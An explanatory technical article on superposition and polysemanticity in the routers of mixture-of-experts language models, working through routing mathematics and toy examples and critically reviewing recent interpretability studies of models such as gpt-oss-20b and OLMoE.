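# Superposition in the router of mixture-of-experts models

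## How routing works and where superposition could enter

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, in a layer and runs only a few of them on each input. A small learned map, the router (or gating network), chooses which experts process each token (a word or part of a word). This design lets developers add parameters without a proportional increase in computation. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) describes it as the dominant design for frontier language models.

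*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) points out that text contains far more distinct topics, constructions and patterns of reasoning than any layer has experts, so the experts have to share them out somehow. The router's choice looks like the easiest part of the model to interpret, because it is a discrete selection from a few dozen or a few hundred experts, but the list of selected experts would label what the model is processing only if each expert handled one subject. Superposition and polysemanticity, two ideas from research on ordinary neural networks, describe this kind of sharing. Researchers have only recently begun to study how far either applies to the router, and most of the measurements date from 2025 and 2026 and cover a few models with public weights.

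### From a token to its selected experts

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer first mixes in information from other tokens (attention), then passes each token's vector separately through a feed-forward network and adds the result back to the stream. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that single network with $N$ feed-forward networks.

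Let $x$ be the token's activation vector as it reaches the router, with $d$ components. The router is a matrix $W_r$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns, and it gives each expert a score:

$$h = W_r x$$

The score $h_i$ is the routing logit of expert $i$. It equals the dot product of $x$ with row $i$ of the matrix, so each row works as a template, and the logit is high when $x$ points along it. A softmax then turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one:

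$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}$$

Top-k routing keeps the $k$ experts with the highest logits. If $\mathcal{T}$ is that co-selected set and $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

The layer saves computation by not running the remaining experts. With four experts, $k = 2$ and logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the softmax gives weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 run, and the layer adds 0.61 times expert 1's output and 0.22 times expert 2's output to the residual stream.

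Because the softmax preserves order, the logits alone determine which experts the router selects. Lasy and colleagues therefore use the routing margin, which is an expert's logit minus the $k$-th largest logit among the other experts. The margin is continuous, although the selection is not. The router selects an expert when its margin is positive. In the example, expert 2 has a margin of 0.5 and expert 3 has a margin of −0.5, so a modest change in $x$ could swap them.

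Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) introduced the sparsely gated layer in this form in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, with random noise added to the scores during training. They trained the router by ordinary gradient descent together with the rest of the network. The router learns through the weights $g_i$ of the selected experts, since the jump from unselected to selected passes no useful gradient. Shazeer and colleagues thought $k$ had to exceed one for this to work, but Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) later trained models with $k = 1$ in *Switch Transformers*.

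Current models use the same scheme with different details. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that appears often in this literature, $x$ has 2,880 components and the router picks 4 of 32 experts, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025); the larger gpt-oss-120b picks 4 of 128. Both take the softmax over the selected experts only, which in the example above would turn 0.61 and 0.22 into 0.73 and 0.27 without changing which experts run. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) adds that in gpt-oss-20b the layer rescales the vector to a standard size before scoring, and the router adds a learned constant to each logit. A newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, selects 8 of 256 experts in each layer, according to *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026).

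Left alone, routers tend to collapse. Shazeer and colleagues observed that a few favoured experts train faster, score higher as a result, and so receive still more tokens. Developers counter this with a load-balancing loss, a training penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly. Fedus and colleagues use

$$\alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average softmax weight of expert $i$ over the batch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength (0.01 in their models). With perfectly even routing every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is $1/N$ and the penalty comes to $\alpha$. If every token went to one expert with full weight, it would be $N$ times as large. Only $P_i$ has a gradient, so the loss acts by lowering the softmax weights of overloaded experts. It counts tokens and takes no account of their content: any division of the text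 that fills the experts evenly satisfies it, whether or not the division makes sense to a person. Some models balance by other means as well. The review *DeepSeek* (2025) describes a bias for each expert in the DeepSeek models, which shifts the ranking towards underused experts.

Many recent models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores, so the router's selections do not reflect all of the layer's computation. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) use shared experts to hold common knowledge so that each routed expert does not have to learn it separately. They also split each expert into smaller ones and select proportionally more of them. Splitting each of 16 experts into four and selecting 8 instead of 2 raises the number of possible sets from 120 to about 4.4 billion, with the same amount of computation.

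### Features, superposition and polysemanticity

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this colon introduces a list". This definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude those that a network has discovered and people have not. The paper tentatively defines features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

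Most work in the field adds an assumption about geometry: each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then, up to a constant vector, a weighted sum

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. A network, or a researcher, can read a feature by taking the dot product of $x$ with its direction. The assumption suits routers particularly well, since a linear router can use only what a dot product can pick out.

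A space of $d$ dimensions can have only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions. Superposition means representing more than $d$ features by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. When one feature is present at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a threshold at zero removes the two false readings. When two are present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the threshold still picks out the right features, though their readings are weaker. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together, and if a non-linear function can filter out the interference. It works much better in high-dimensional spaces, because the number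 of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

Polysemanticity is a different property, and it belongs to a unit of the network. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show one in an image classifier that responds both to dog noses and to metal poles. Superposition across a layer's neurons forces some of this, since with more features than neurons at least two features must share one. The reverse does not hold. Consider two neurons and two unrelated features, with the directions

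$$f_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad f_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1)$$

These two feature directions are orthogonal, and there are as many dimensions as features, so a dot product recovers each feature without interference. There is no superposition, but the first neuron is still polysemantic because it takes the value 0.71 whichever feature is present. This happens because the feature directions don't line up with the neuron axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that the architecture fixes the coordinate axes, training fixes the feature directions, and the two need not match. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) draw the same distinction in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, but then use "more monosemantic" as shorthand for "less superposition", which makes results in this area easy to misread.

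To find feature directions in a trained model, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an activation vector $x$ to a much longer vector $z$ and sets all but the largest entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds $x$ as a sum of learned directions, one for each entry that remains. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction. The entries of $z$ are called SAE latents. For gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues use SAEs that represent 2,880 numbers with 131,072 latents, of which 64 or 128 are active on each token. Many latents have a recognisable meaning, so researchers use them as stand-ins for features. They are only stand-ins because the reconstruction is imperfect and the training objective doesn't measure whether a latent is meaningful.

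### Three claims about the router

The vector $x$ may already hold its features in superposition before it reaches the router. After the router has selected the experts, sparse routing might reduce superposition inside them. Discussions of "superposition in the router" often conflate three other claims, which are about routing itself.

One possibility is that the router's weights read more features than they have directions. The router of gpt-oss-20b has 32 rows, so it can read $x$ along at most 32 independent directions, however many features $x$ contains. If more than 32 features each have their own influence on the logits, they must overlap there, which is superposition in the strict sense of Elhage and colleagues. A list of features longer than the number of independent directions in $W_r$ would support this claim if adding or removing each feature in $x$ changed which experts run. Overlap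 with the router's rows is too weak a test, since almost any random direction overlaps with them a little. A short list of features that accounts for nearly every selection would be evidence against the claim.

Another claim is that the selection of a single expert is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. The residual stream has no natural axes, but top-k routing treats each expert's logit separately, so it makes sense to ask whether an expert has one meaning, as it does for a neuron. Lasy and colleagues call the view that unrelated features share an expert the superposed specialisation hypothesis. The rival domain specialisation hypothesis holds that each expert serves one coherent domain, such as medical text. Having more features than experts is compatible with both hypotheses, because one expert could respond to anatomy, diseases and surgery and still cover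 a single subject.

The observation to look for is one expert whose margin rises on account of feature A in some texts and feature B in others, where A and B have no subject in common. When $x$ is the router's direct input and the router is linear, the contribution of a feature to the margin is easy to write down:

$$a_f \, f \cdot (w_i - w_j)$$

Here $a_f$ is the feature's strength, $f$ is its direction, $w_i$ is the row for expert $i$, and $w_j$ is the row for the expert that currently sets the threshold. Removing the feature lowers the margin by this amount, as long as the threshold expert stays the same. Finding that an expert often runs on Spanish text would not refute polysemantic selection, because the same expert may also run on many other kinds of text.

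The remaining claim is that a combination of experts marks a feature that no single expert marks. Black and colleagues give a hypothetical example with neurons. One neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Either alone is ambiguous, but both together indicate a car wheel. Experts could work the same way, either within a layer through the set of experts selected together, or across layers through the expert path, the sequence of experts that a token visits. A router that picks 4 of 32 experts has 35,960 possible sets, so combinations could mark many features. Predicting a feature better from the whole set than from one expert is weak evidence for the claim, because a set always carries at least as much information as any of its members. Stronger evidence would be a set that the router selects mostly when the feature is present,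 even though each member is common in texts without it.

Small made-up routers show that these claims are independent. Suppose a router has four experts and top-2 routing, and its inputs contain one of three unrelated features at a time, with orthogonal directions $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. Let the rows of $W_r$ be $f_1 + f_2 + f_3$, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. A token with $f_1$ gets logits of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so experts 1 and 2 run. Similarly, $f_2$ selects experts 1 and 3, and $f_3$ selects experts 1 and 4. The selection of expert 1 is polysemantic because all three features cause it. But the rows span three dimensions, one for each feature, so the weights contain no superposition, and the selection of expert 2, 3 or 4 is enough to identify the feature.

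If the rows are instead $f_1$, $f_1 + f_2$, $f_2 + f_3$ and $f_3$, the feature $f_2$ selects experts 2 and 3. Expert 2 also runs for $f_1$ and expert 3 also runs for $f_3$, so only the combination of the two identifies $f_2$. Selection is polysemantic here, again with three directions for three features.

Combinations of experts can also carry meaning without polysemantic selection. Suppose one expert's row detects French, another's detects law and a third's detects cookery, while a general expert with a constant logit of one half fills any slot left over. The router then selects the first two experts together only for French law, even though each is selected for a single subject and French law has no direction of its own.

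Superposition can also occur in the router's weights alone. Suppose a router chooses one of two experts for each token. The first row of its weights is the sum of the directions for anatomy, diseases and surgery, and the second is the sum of those for loops, functions and variables. Six features share two directions, yet one expert handles medicine and the other programming. Because only one expert runs per token, there is no combination of experts to interpret.

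## How a linear router reads many features through few directions

Because the router is linear, its response to a mixture of features is the sum of its responses to each feature alone. We can therefore work out mathematically how features overlap in the router's weights and when that overlap amounts to superposition.

### From features to routing logits

Write the router's input as a constant vector, plus a weighted sum of feature directions, plus whatever the list of features leaves out:

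$$x = b + \sum_f a_f f + \varepsilon$$

Multiplying by row $w_i$ of the router matrix gives the logit of expert $i$:

$$h_i = w_i \cdot b + \sum_f a_f\,(w_i \cdot f) + w_i \cdot \varepsilon$$

Each feature adds its strength $a_f$ times a fixed number, $w_i \cdot f$, to expert $i$'s logit. Stacking these numbers for all $N$ experts gives the feature's logit column, $c_f = W_r f$. For every unit of strength, a feature with the column (3, 0, −1) raises expert 1's logit by 3, leaves expert 2's unchanged and lowers expert 3's by 1. Two features with the same column have the same effect on routing, even if their directions in $x$ are very different. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats this as the basic limitation of the standard design, because each expert has a single vector and the router can therefore tell inputs apart only by one projection per expert.

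The formula is exact only when the features add up to the vector that the router multiplies. The features from the SAEs that Lasy and colleagues use on gpt-oss-20b don't fully add up to it. These SAEs were trained on the residual stream before the layer's attention block, so they leave out what attention adds before the router acts. They also leave between 4% and 23% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer and the number of active latents. What the latents leave out can change which experts the router selects when the experts' scores are close.

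Only the differences between the entries of a feature's column affect selection, so a large dot product with an expert's row doesn't by itself mean that the feature favours that expert. For example, a feature with the column (2, 2, 2) raises every logit equally and changes no selection. Subtracting the column's mean from each entry therefore doesn't affect selection. The entries of the centred column sum to zero, which leaves at most $N - 1$ independent directions.

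In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) apply the same correction to whole routers by subtracting the average row from every row. Running four models with the centred logits changed neither the sets of experts selected nor the language-modelling loss. The models have 32, 64, 16 and 62 experts, and their centred routers have 31, 63, 15 and 61 independent directions, the largest numbers possible. These trained routers therefore respond to as many independent directions as they can, though this count includes directions to which they respond only weakly.

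gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, so only 31 directions can affect expert selection. The SAE has 131,072 latents, which is about 45 for each dimension of $x$ and more than 4,200 for each of those 31 directions. Even if we knew exactly which 64 latents were active on a token, the 31 differences between logits could not determine their strengths, since a system with 31 equations and 64 unknowns has many solutions. We therefore can't recover everything the SAE finds in $x$ from the logits, whatever the router learned in training.

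### Six features and three experts

A router with three experts is small enough to work through by hand. Give it six features whose logit columns are the six ways of ordering the numbers 0, 1 and 2:

| Logit column | After subtracting the mean | Expert selected under top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0), "diode" | (1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| (2, 0, 1), "bruise" | (1, −1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 2) | (0, −1, 1) | 3 |
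| (0, 1, 2) | (−1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| (0, 2, 1), "invoice" | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 2, 0) | (0, 1, −1) | 2 |

The centred columns all have length $\sqrt{2}$, and each has a dot product of 1 with the next one down the table (and the last with the first). The cosine between neighbours is therefore ½, so they are 60 degrees apart. Since the entries of each column sum to zero, all six lie in one plane, where they form a regular hexagon. Even if the six feature directions in $x$ are orthogonal, the router makes them overlap by mapping them into two dimensions.

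Two of the names come from a real expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues report that its associated latents include one for injury words such as "bruised" and one for electronic components such as diodes.

When "bruise" is the only active feature and has strength 1, the router's logits are 2, 0 and 1. For "diode" under the same conditions, they are 2, 1 and 0. Both features select expert 1 with a routing margin of 1 and a softmax weight of about 0.67. They differ only in which expert ranks second, and top-1 routing doesn't run that expert. Top-2 routing would distinguish them by selecting experts 1 and 3 for "bruise" and experts 1 and 2 for "diode". Even under top-1 routing, expert 1 can still process injuries and components differently because it receives the whole vector $x$.

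Now add "invoice" at strength 1.2 to a token that has "bruise" at strength 1:

$$(2, 0, 1) + 1.2 \times (0, 2, 1) = (2,\ 2.4,\ 2.2)$$

Expert 1's margin is now 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so expert 2 runs instead. "Bruise" is as strong as before and still contributes 2 to expert 1's logit, but "invoice" interferes with its effect. Their centred columns are exact opposites, so most of the two contributions cancel, leaving (−0.2, 0.2, 0). A token with "invoice" alone at strength 0.2 would give the same differences between logits, so the router can't distinguish that token from this one, in which both features are strong.

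When "invoice" has strength $s$, the logits of experts 1, 2 and 3 are 2, $2s$ and $1 + s$. Expert 1's margin is its logit minus the higher of the other two. When $s$ is below 1, expert 3 has the second-highest logit and the margin is $1 - s$. When $s$ is above 1, expert 2 overtakes expert 3 and the margin becomes $2 - 2s$, which is negative, so expert 1 loses. Each additional unit of "invoice" now lowers the margin by 2 instead of 1.

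The angle between two columns is a poor guide to how much they interfere. "Invoice" lies 180 degrees from "bruise" and only 120 degrees from "diode", yet "diode" loses expert 1 when "invoice" reaches strength 0.5, while "bruise" keeps it until strength 1. This is because "invoice" mainly raises expert 2, which is the runner-up for "diode". Labzin and colleagues prove that the selected set can't change as long as every centred logit moves by less than half the gap between the $k$-th and the next-highest logit. In the example the gap is 1 and "invoice" moves the centred logits by at most $s$, so any strength below 0.5 leaves the selection unchanged for both features. The threshold of half the gap can't be raised in general, because "diode" loses expert 1 at exactly that point.

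Interference can also help. If "bruise" and "diode" occur together, the logits are 4, 1 and 1, and expert 1's margin rises from 1 to 3.

### Whether the router has to use superposition

If more than $N - 1$ features have non-zero centred columns, some of those columns must overlap. In gpt-oss-20b, 32 such features are enough to force an overlap, and the model surely has that many. A random direction in a 2,880-dimensional space has about 10% of its length inside the 32 dimensions that the router reads, so nearly every latent has some effect on the logits. The same would be true of an untrained router with random weights, so we can't infer from this what the router has learned.

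Lasy and colleagues point out that there are more fine-grained categories than experts, and even the 35,960 possible sets of four experts in gpt-oss-20b are fewer than its SAE latents. Some features must therefore share a selection of experts, but counting experts, like counting directions, doesn't show that the router represents the individual features that share one.

A router can choose experts without recovering the features in $x$. The selected experts receive all of $x$, and the residual stream carries it onward, so the rest of the model can still use any distinction the router drops. The router can drop distinctions by giving a feature a centred column of zero, which ignores it, or by giving several features centred columns that point the same way, which merges them. Merged features affect the selection as a single feature whose strength is the weighted sum of theirs.

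The two-expert router described earlier, with one row for medicine and one for programming, merges features. Every medical feature has the column (1, 0) and every programming feature has (0, 1), so the choice of expert depends only on which group has the greater total strength. This is superposition only in a loose sense, because the router does not distinguish among the three features in either group. A larger router could similarly merge thousands of latents into 31 groups with orthogonal columns, ignore the other latents, and have no interference between groups.

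Choosing experts also takes few directions. With top-1 routing, two are enough for any number of experts. For example, if 32 expert vectors of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, an input that points in the same direction as one of them selects that expert. However, this requires precision, because neighbouring vectors are only 11.25 degrees apart and the winning logit exceeds the next by just 0.02 for an input of length 1.

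Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, work out how many directions a router needs to select $k$ of $M$ experts by a clear margin. They replace the router matrix with a product of two thin matrices, so the router first compresses the input to $r$ numbers and then scores every expert from those. They prove that an $r$ of order $k^2 \log(M/k)$ is enough to make every set of $k$ experts selectable, so for fixed $k$, $r$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of $M$. The proof starts with one axis per expert and, for each set of $k$ experts, an input that is positive on their axes and negative on all others. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, these vectors fit into far fewer dimensions with only small changes to their dot products. If the changes are small enough, every selected expert still scores above every unselected one.

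They also prove a lower bound. If two inputs select different sets, each by a margin of at least $\eta$, then their compressed versions must lie at least $\eta$ apart. Only a limited number of such points fit inside a ball of radius 1, so $r$ directions can support at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2}{\eta}\right)^r$$

different sets. For 4 of 32 experts and a margin of 0.1, this rules out three directions but allows four. The upper bound contains an unspecified constant, so it gives a rate of growth and no figure for a particular model.

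Wong and colleagues also tested low-rank routers in training, on a synthetic phonebook of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. A model with 192 experts per layer and a width of 128 memorised as many entries with a 16-direction router as with an ordinary one. Because the names and numbers have no subject matter, the experiment tests storage and is only weak evidence of how routers handle language. But it shows that a router can use many experts well with few directions. The expert vectors in such a router overlap because there are more of them than dimensions. An ordinary router such as that of gpt-oss-20b has far fewer experts than dimensions, so its expert vectors do not need to overlap.

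Trained language models seem to use more directions than the minimum. Labzin and colleagues reduced the routers of OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, to their strongest directions and tried to predict each layer's selection from the preceding layer. The predictions recovered 32% of the selected experts with 2 directions, 57% with 16, and 70% with all 63. All 63 directions reproduce the selection perfectly when read at the layer itself, so the missing 30% must come from the prediction between layers. The steady rise still suggests that the weaker directions carry information about which experts to run.

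Superposition is still possible, but it has to be shown. The test given earlier requires that there be more features than independent directions, and that adding or removing each feature change which experts run. A router that passes this test has features in superposition if two further conditions hold. The features' centred columns must point in different directions, which excludes merging, and the features must occur together rarely enough, or weakly enough, that each one usually keeps its effect. The hexagon, with six features in two dimensions, meets these requirements if its features rarely occur together. Its logits then hold six features in superposition, and top-1 selection merges them into three pairs.

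A measure of overlap alone can't distinguish superposition from merging. In their toy models, Chaudhari and colleagues judge whether a feature is in superposition by summing the squared dot products between its unit direction and the directions of the other features. They apply this measure to the weights that represent features, not to the router. But their toy router maps features straight to logits, so the columns of its weight matrix are the ones discussed here. Applied to these columns, the measure would be zero for a feature that overlaps with no other, but positive both for two neighbours on the hexagon and for two features with identical columns.

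### The visible and blind parts of an activation

One can study what a router reads without any list of features. Ye and colleagues split each activation into a part that the router can read and a part that it can't. They begin with a singular value decomposition of the router matrix, which factors any matrix into rotations and stretches:

$$W_r = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are orthogonal directions of length 1 in activation space, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ (the singular values) measure how strongly the logits respond along each of them. Ye and colleagues keep only the directions with non-zero singular values, of which there are at most $N$ in a router with fewer experts than dimensions. These directions span the router-visible subspace. The next step projects the activation onto that subspace and assigns the remainder to the blind part:

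$$x_{\text{vis}} = V V^{\top} x, \qquad x_{\text{blind}} = x - x_{\text{vis}}$$

By construction $W_r x_{\text{blind}} = 0$, so replacing the blind part with any other vector in the same subspace leaves every logit unchanged. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible subspace has at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions, or 1.1%. The method needs no tuning or training, so it avoids the errors that SAEs introduce.

The split divides each feature's direction into a visible part and a blind part. In the three-expert router above, if the six feature directions are orthogonal and of equal length, exactly half of each feature's squared length lies in the visible subspace. A feature that strongly affects selection can therefore also have a large blind part, and the two parts grow and shrink together. Ye and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict the expert with the highest logit. Probes on the visible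 part were right about 99% of the time. Because the two parts vary together, probes on the blind part were still right about 67% of the time, even though the blind part has no influence on which expert has the highest logit.

Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content". The visible part is somewhat larger than what controls selection, because one of its directions can raise or lower all logits equally. Labzin and colleagues remove that direction by centring the router. The visible part also carries content, since the selected experts process it along with everything else in $x$. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) found evidence in OLMoE that experts use the information by which the router selects them. They kept the selected experts and their weights fixed, and removed the component along each selected expert's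 own router row from that expert's input. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing other directions that the same experts' weights respond to.

Some routers add a constant bias to each expert's logit, which shifts the margins between experts without altering any feature's column. Suppose expert 2 in the three-expert example has a bias of 1.5. "Bruise" now gives logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 and still selects expert 1, while "diode" gives 2, 2.5 and 0 and selects expert 2. The two features shared an expert before the bias was added, and now they select different ones even though the router matrix is the same. In models that use such biases to balance the load, the expert that a feature selects can therefore depend on how heavily each expert was used during training.

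Rescaling the activation to a standard size can change the selection only if the router has biases, because otherwise it multiplies all logits by the same positive number. If a token sent to the same router has so much additional blind content that normalisation halves the strength of "bruise", the logits become 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and expert 2 runs instead of expert 1. The blind content changes the selection by making the visible part smaller relative to the bias. The guarantee of Ye and colleagues therefore applies to the vector after normalisation. Many normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, and anyone who splits the vector before normalisation has to include those factors in the router matrix. Ye and colleagues discuss neither effect, although gpt-oss-20b, one of their six models, has both router biases and normalisation.

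### Which coordinates trained routers weight most

Ye and colleagues found that the routers in their six models put large weights on coordinates of the residual stream that have large values. For each coordinate, they averaged the absolute activation over about 500,000 tokens and the absolute router weight over all experts. The two averages correlate at about 0.6 overall, but the correlation ranges from 0.11 in an early layer of GLM-4.5-Air to 0.87 in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

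They then trained probes to predict the top expert from the 2% of coordinates with the largest average activation, and compared them with probes on a random 2%. The ranges below cover the layers for which they report values, roughly every fourth one:

| Model | Width | Experts | Correlation of weights and activations | Top expert predicted from loudest 2% | Top expert predicted from random 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
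| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 0.46 to 0.87 | 47% to 61% | 1% to 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 0.22 to 0.56 | 57% to 78% | 4% to 6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 0.11 to 0.63 | 31% to 41% | 1% to 2% |
| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 0.67 to 0.82 | 48% to 57% | 2% to 3% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 0.22 to 0.83 | 37% to 72% | 2% to 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 0.63 to 0.81 | 50% to 60% | 2% |

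Ye and colleagues conclude that routers amplify the coordinates that are already loud, and that a small set of coordinates is causally sufficient to drive the choice of expert. The loudest coordinates carry much information about the top expert, since the gap between them and random ones is large in every model.

The causal wording is stronger than the experiment supports. A probe learns its own weights, so it can show that these coordinates predict the choice of experts without showing that the router uses them to choose. For the same reason, the 67% accuracy of probes on the blind part doesn't show that the router reads that part. A direct test would set all other coordinates to zero, run the model's own router and count how often it selects the same experts. The comparison with random coordinates also depends on scale, because without rescaling an ordinary probe can learn more easily from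 large inputs than from small ones. Ye and colleagues don't report whether they rescaled the coordinates before training.

These figures are also weak evidence that the choice uses only a fraction of the router's capacity. The probes do best in gpt-oss-20b, where 2% of the coordinates is about 58 numbers and the router has only 32 rows, so the probe had more inputs than the router has directions. In the other models, 2% of the coordinates is fewer than the number of experts, but the probes missed the top expert on roughly half of all tokens or more in most layers.

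Ahrac and colleagues suggest that the correlation could arise without amplification. During training, each token changes an expert's router row by that token's activation vector times a single number. A row built from many such updates tends to have a similar profile to the activations, with large values in the same coordinates. Modern optimisers adjust the step size for each weight separately, which should weaken this effect, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

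Load balancing may add to it. The usual load-balancing loss updates every expert's row along $x$ on every token, including the rows of experts the token didn't select. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with about a billion parameters each, one with this loss and one that balances only through biases. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between different router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. If the rows are about equally long, a cosine of 0.6 means that about 60% of their squared length belongs to a vector they all share. That shared vector shifts all logits equally, so it doesn't affect which experts run. Ye and colleagues averaged the absolute weights without subtracting it, so some of the weight they found on loud coordinates may be irrelevant to selection. Repeating their measurement with the shared vector subtracted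 would show how much.

A comparison by Labzin and colleagues avoids reliance on individual coordinates. For each model they took the directions that the centred router reads, and an equal number of directions along which the activations vary most (the leading principal components). From each set of directions they trained a linear decoder of the same size to reconstruct the logits on text from WikiText-2, and counted how many of the selected experts it recovered:

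| Model | Directions | Recovered from the router's directions | Recovered from the principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 31 | 99.9% | 79.8% |
| OLMoE | 63 | 99.8% | 66.9% |
| Phi-tiny-MoE | 15 | 98.9% | 40.5% |
| IBM shared-expert model | 61 | 99.8% | 58.9% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column of results are expected, since those directions contain everything that the router uses. The principal components recover between two fifths and four fifths of the selected experts, depending on the model, so the directions of greatest variation do carry information about routing. The router must use less prominent directions to help select the rest. In both studies, the most prominent parts of the activation only partly account for which experts are selected.

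### Language, token identity and position

Ye and colleagues also trained probes on the two parts to identify the language of the text, the token itself (among the 100 most frequent) and the token's position in the sequence. They measured how much information the probes recovered on a common scale. In all six models, the blind part carried more of this information than the visible part. The difference was largest in the middle layers and shrank in the first and last ones. They conclude that language, token identity and position "do not drive expert selection" in the middle of the network.

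If that is right, fewer features could be in superposition in the router, because a router that ignores these properties does not need to represent them. But the blind part is much larger than the visible part. In gpt-oss-20b the blind part has at least 2,848 dimensions and the visible part at most 32, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B the numbers are 1,920 and 128. A probe with 2,848 inputs will usually recover more about almost any property than a probe with 32, whichever 32 dimensions it gets. Ye and colleagues do not compare the visible part with a random subspace of the same size. If language were harder to identify from the visible part than from such a subspace, the router would be reading directions that carry unusually little about language. If it were about equally hard, the difference they found would reflect only the number of dimensions. Labzin and colleagues do make an equal-sized comparison,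 but it concerns the choice of experts and not these properties.

The amount of information in the visible part also differs from its influence on selection. A property with only two values, such as whether a text is in Spanish, needs just one direction but can still affect selection. If a feature for Spanish has strength 10 on a token and its direction has a dot product of 0.2 with the difference between two experts' rows, it shifts the margin between them by 2, which was enough to change the selection in the three-expert example. Conversely, a probe could identify Spanish perfectly from a component that raises all logits equally and so has no influence on selection. Removing the feature's direction from the router's input and counting the tokens whose selected experts change would measure the influence directly.

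## Why training might send unrelated concepts to the same expert

Some features have to share an expert, but the mathematics of a linear router does not determine which ones. A router could pair anatomy with surgery just as easily as with electronic components. Lasy and colleagues suggest that training might favour the unrelated pairing because unrelated features interfere less with each other inside an expert, and because the load-balancing loss can force the router to split up a topic. Other researchers explain expert selection by how router and expert weights develop together, how activations are arranged in space, or what processing tokens need. Not all of these explanations imply that an expert's features are unrelated.

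### Interference inside an expert

A network computes in superposition when it carries out more operations than it has neurons by having the operations share neurons. Suppose an expert has four neurons, and each of six operations switches on a different pair of them. A later layer treats an operation as done when both of its neurons are on. If a token needs one operation, only that operation's pair is fully on, and the later layer gets the right result. But if a token needs both the operation on neurons 1 and 2 and the one on neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are on, and the later layer treats all six operations as done though only two ran. Sharing neurons this way therefore works only if a token rarely needs two of the expert's operations at once.

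How often overlapping neurons cause errors depends on how often the features that share them occur together. Suppose two features are each active on 10,000 tokens in a million. If they are independent, they coincide on about 100 of those million tokens. If they are correlated so strongly that half of the tokens with one feature also have the other, they coincide on 5,000, and the overlap causes errors 50 times as often. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks tend to represent correlated features in orthogonal directions, which avoids this problem. Lasy and colleagues extend the idea to experts. Features for anatomy and diseases often occur together, while features for anatomy and electronic components rarely do, so an expert can handle anatomy and electronic components with fewer errors.

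However, this argument depends on how often features coincide, not on what they mean, and some closely related features almost never coincide. A token is rarely part of both a French and a Spanish sentence, and no token is both "Monday" and "Tuesday". Such pairs coincide even less often than independent features, so an expert for Romance languages or for days of the week would have a coherent subject and little interference. Related features may also need similar processing, in which case sharing neurons saves capacity.

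Interference should do more to separate correlated features in models that select more experts per token (a larger $k$). Under top-1 routing, giving anatomy and diseases separate experts does not help a token that has both features, because only one expert runs and it must process both. If several experts run, each can process one of the features.

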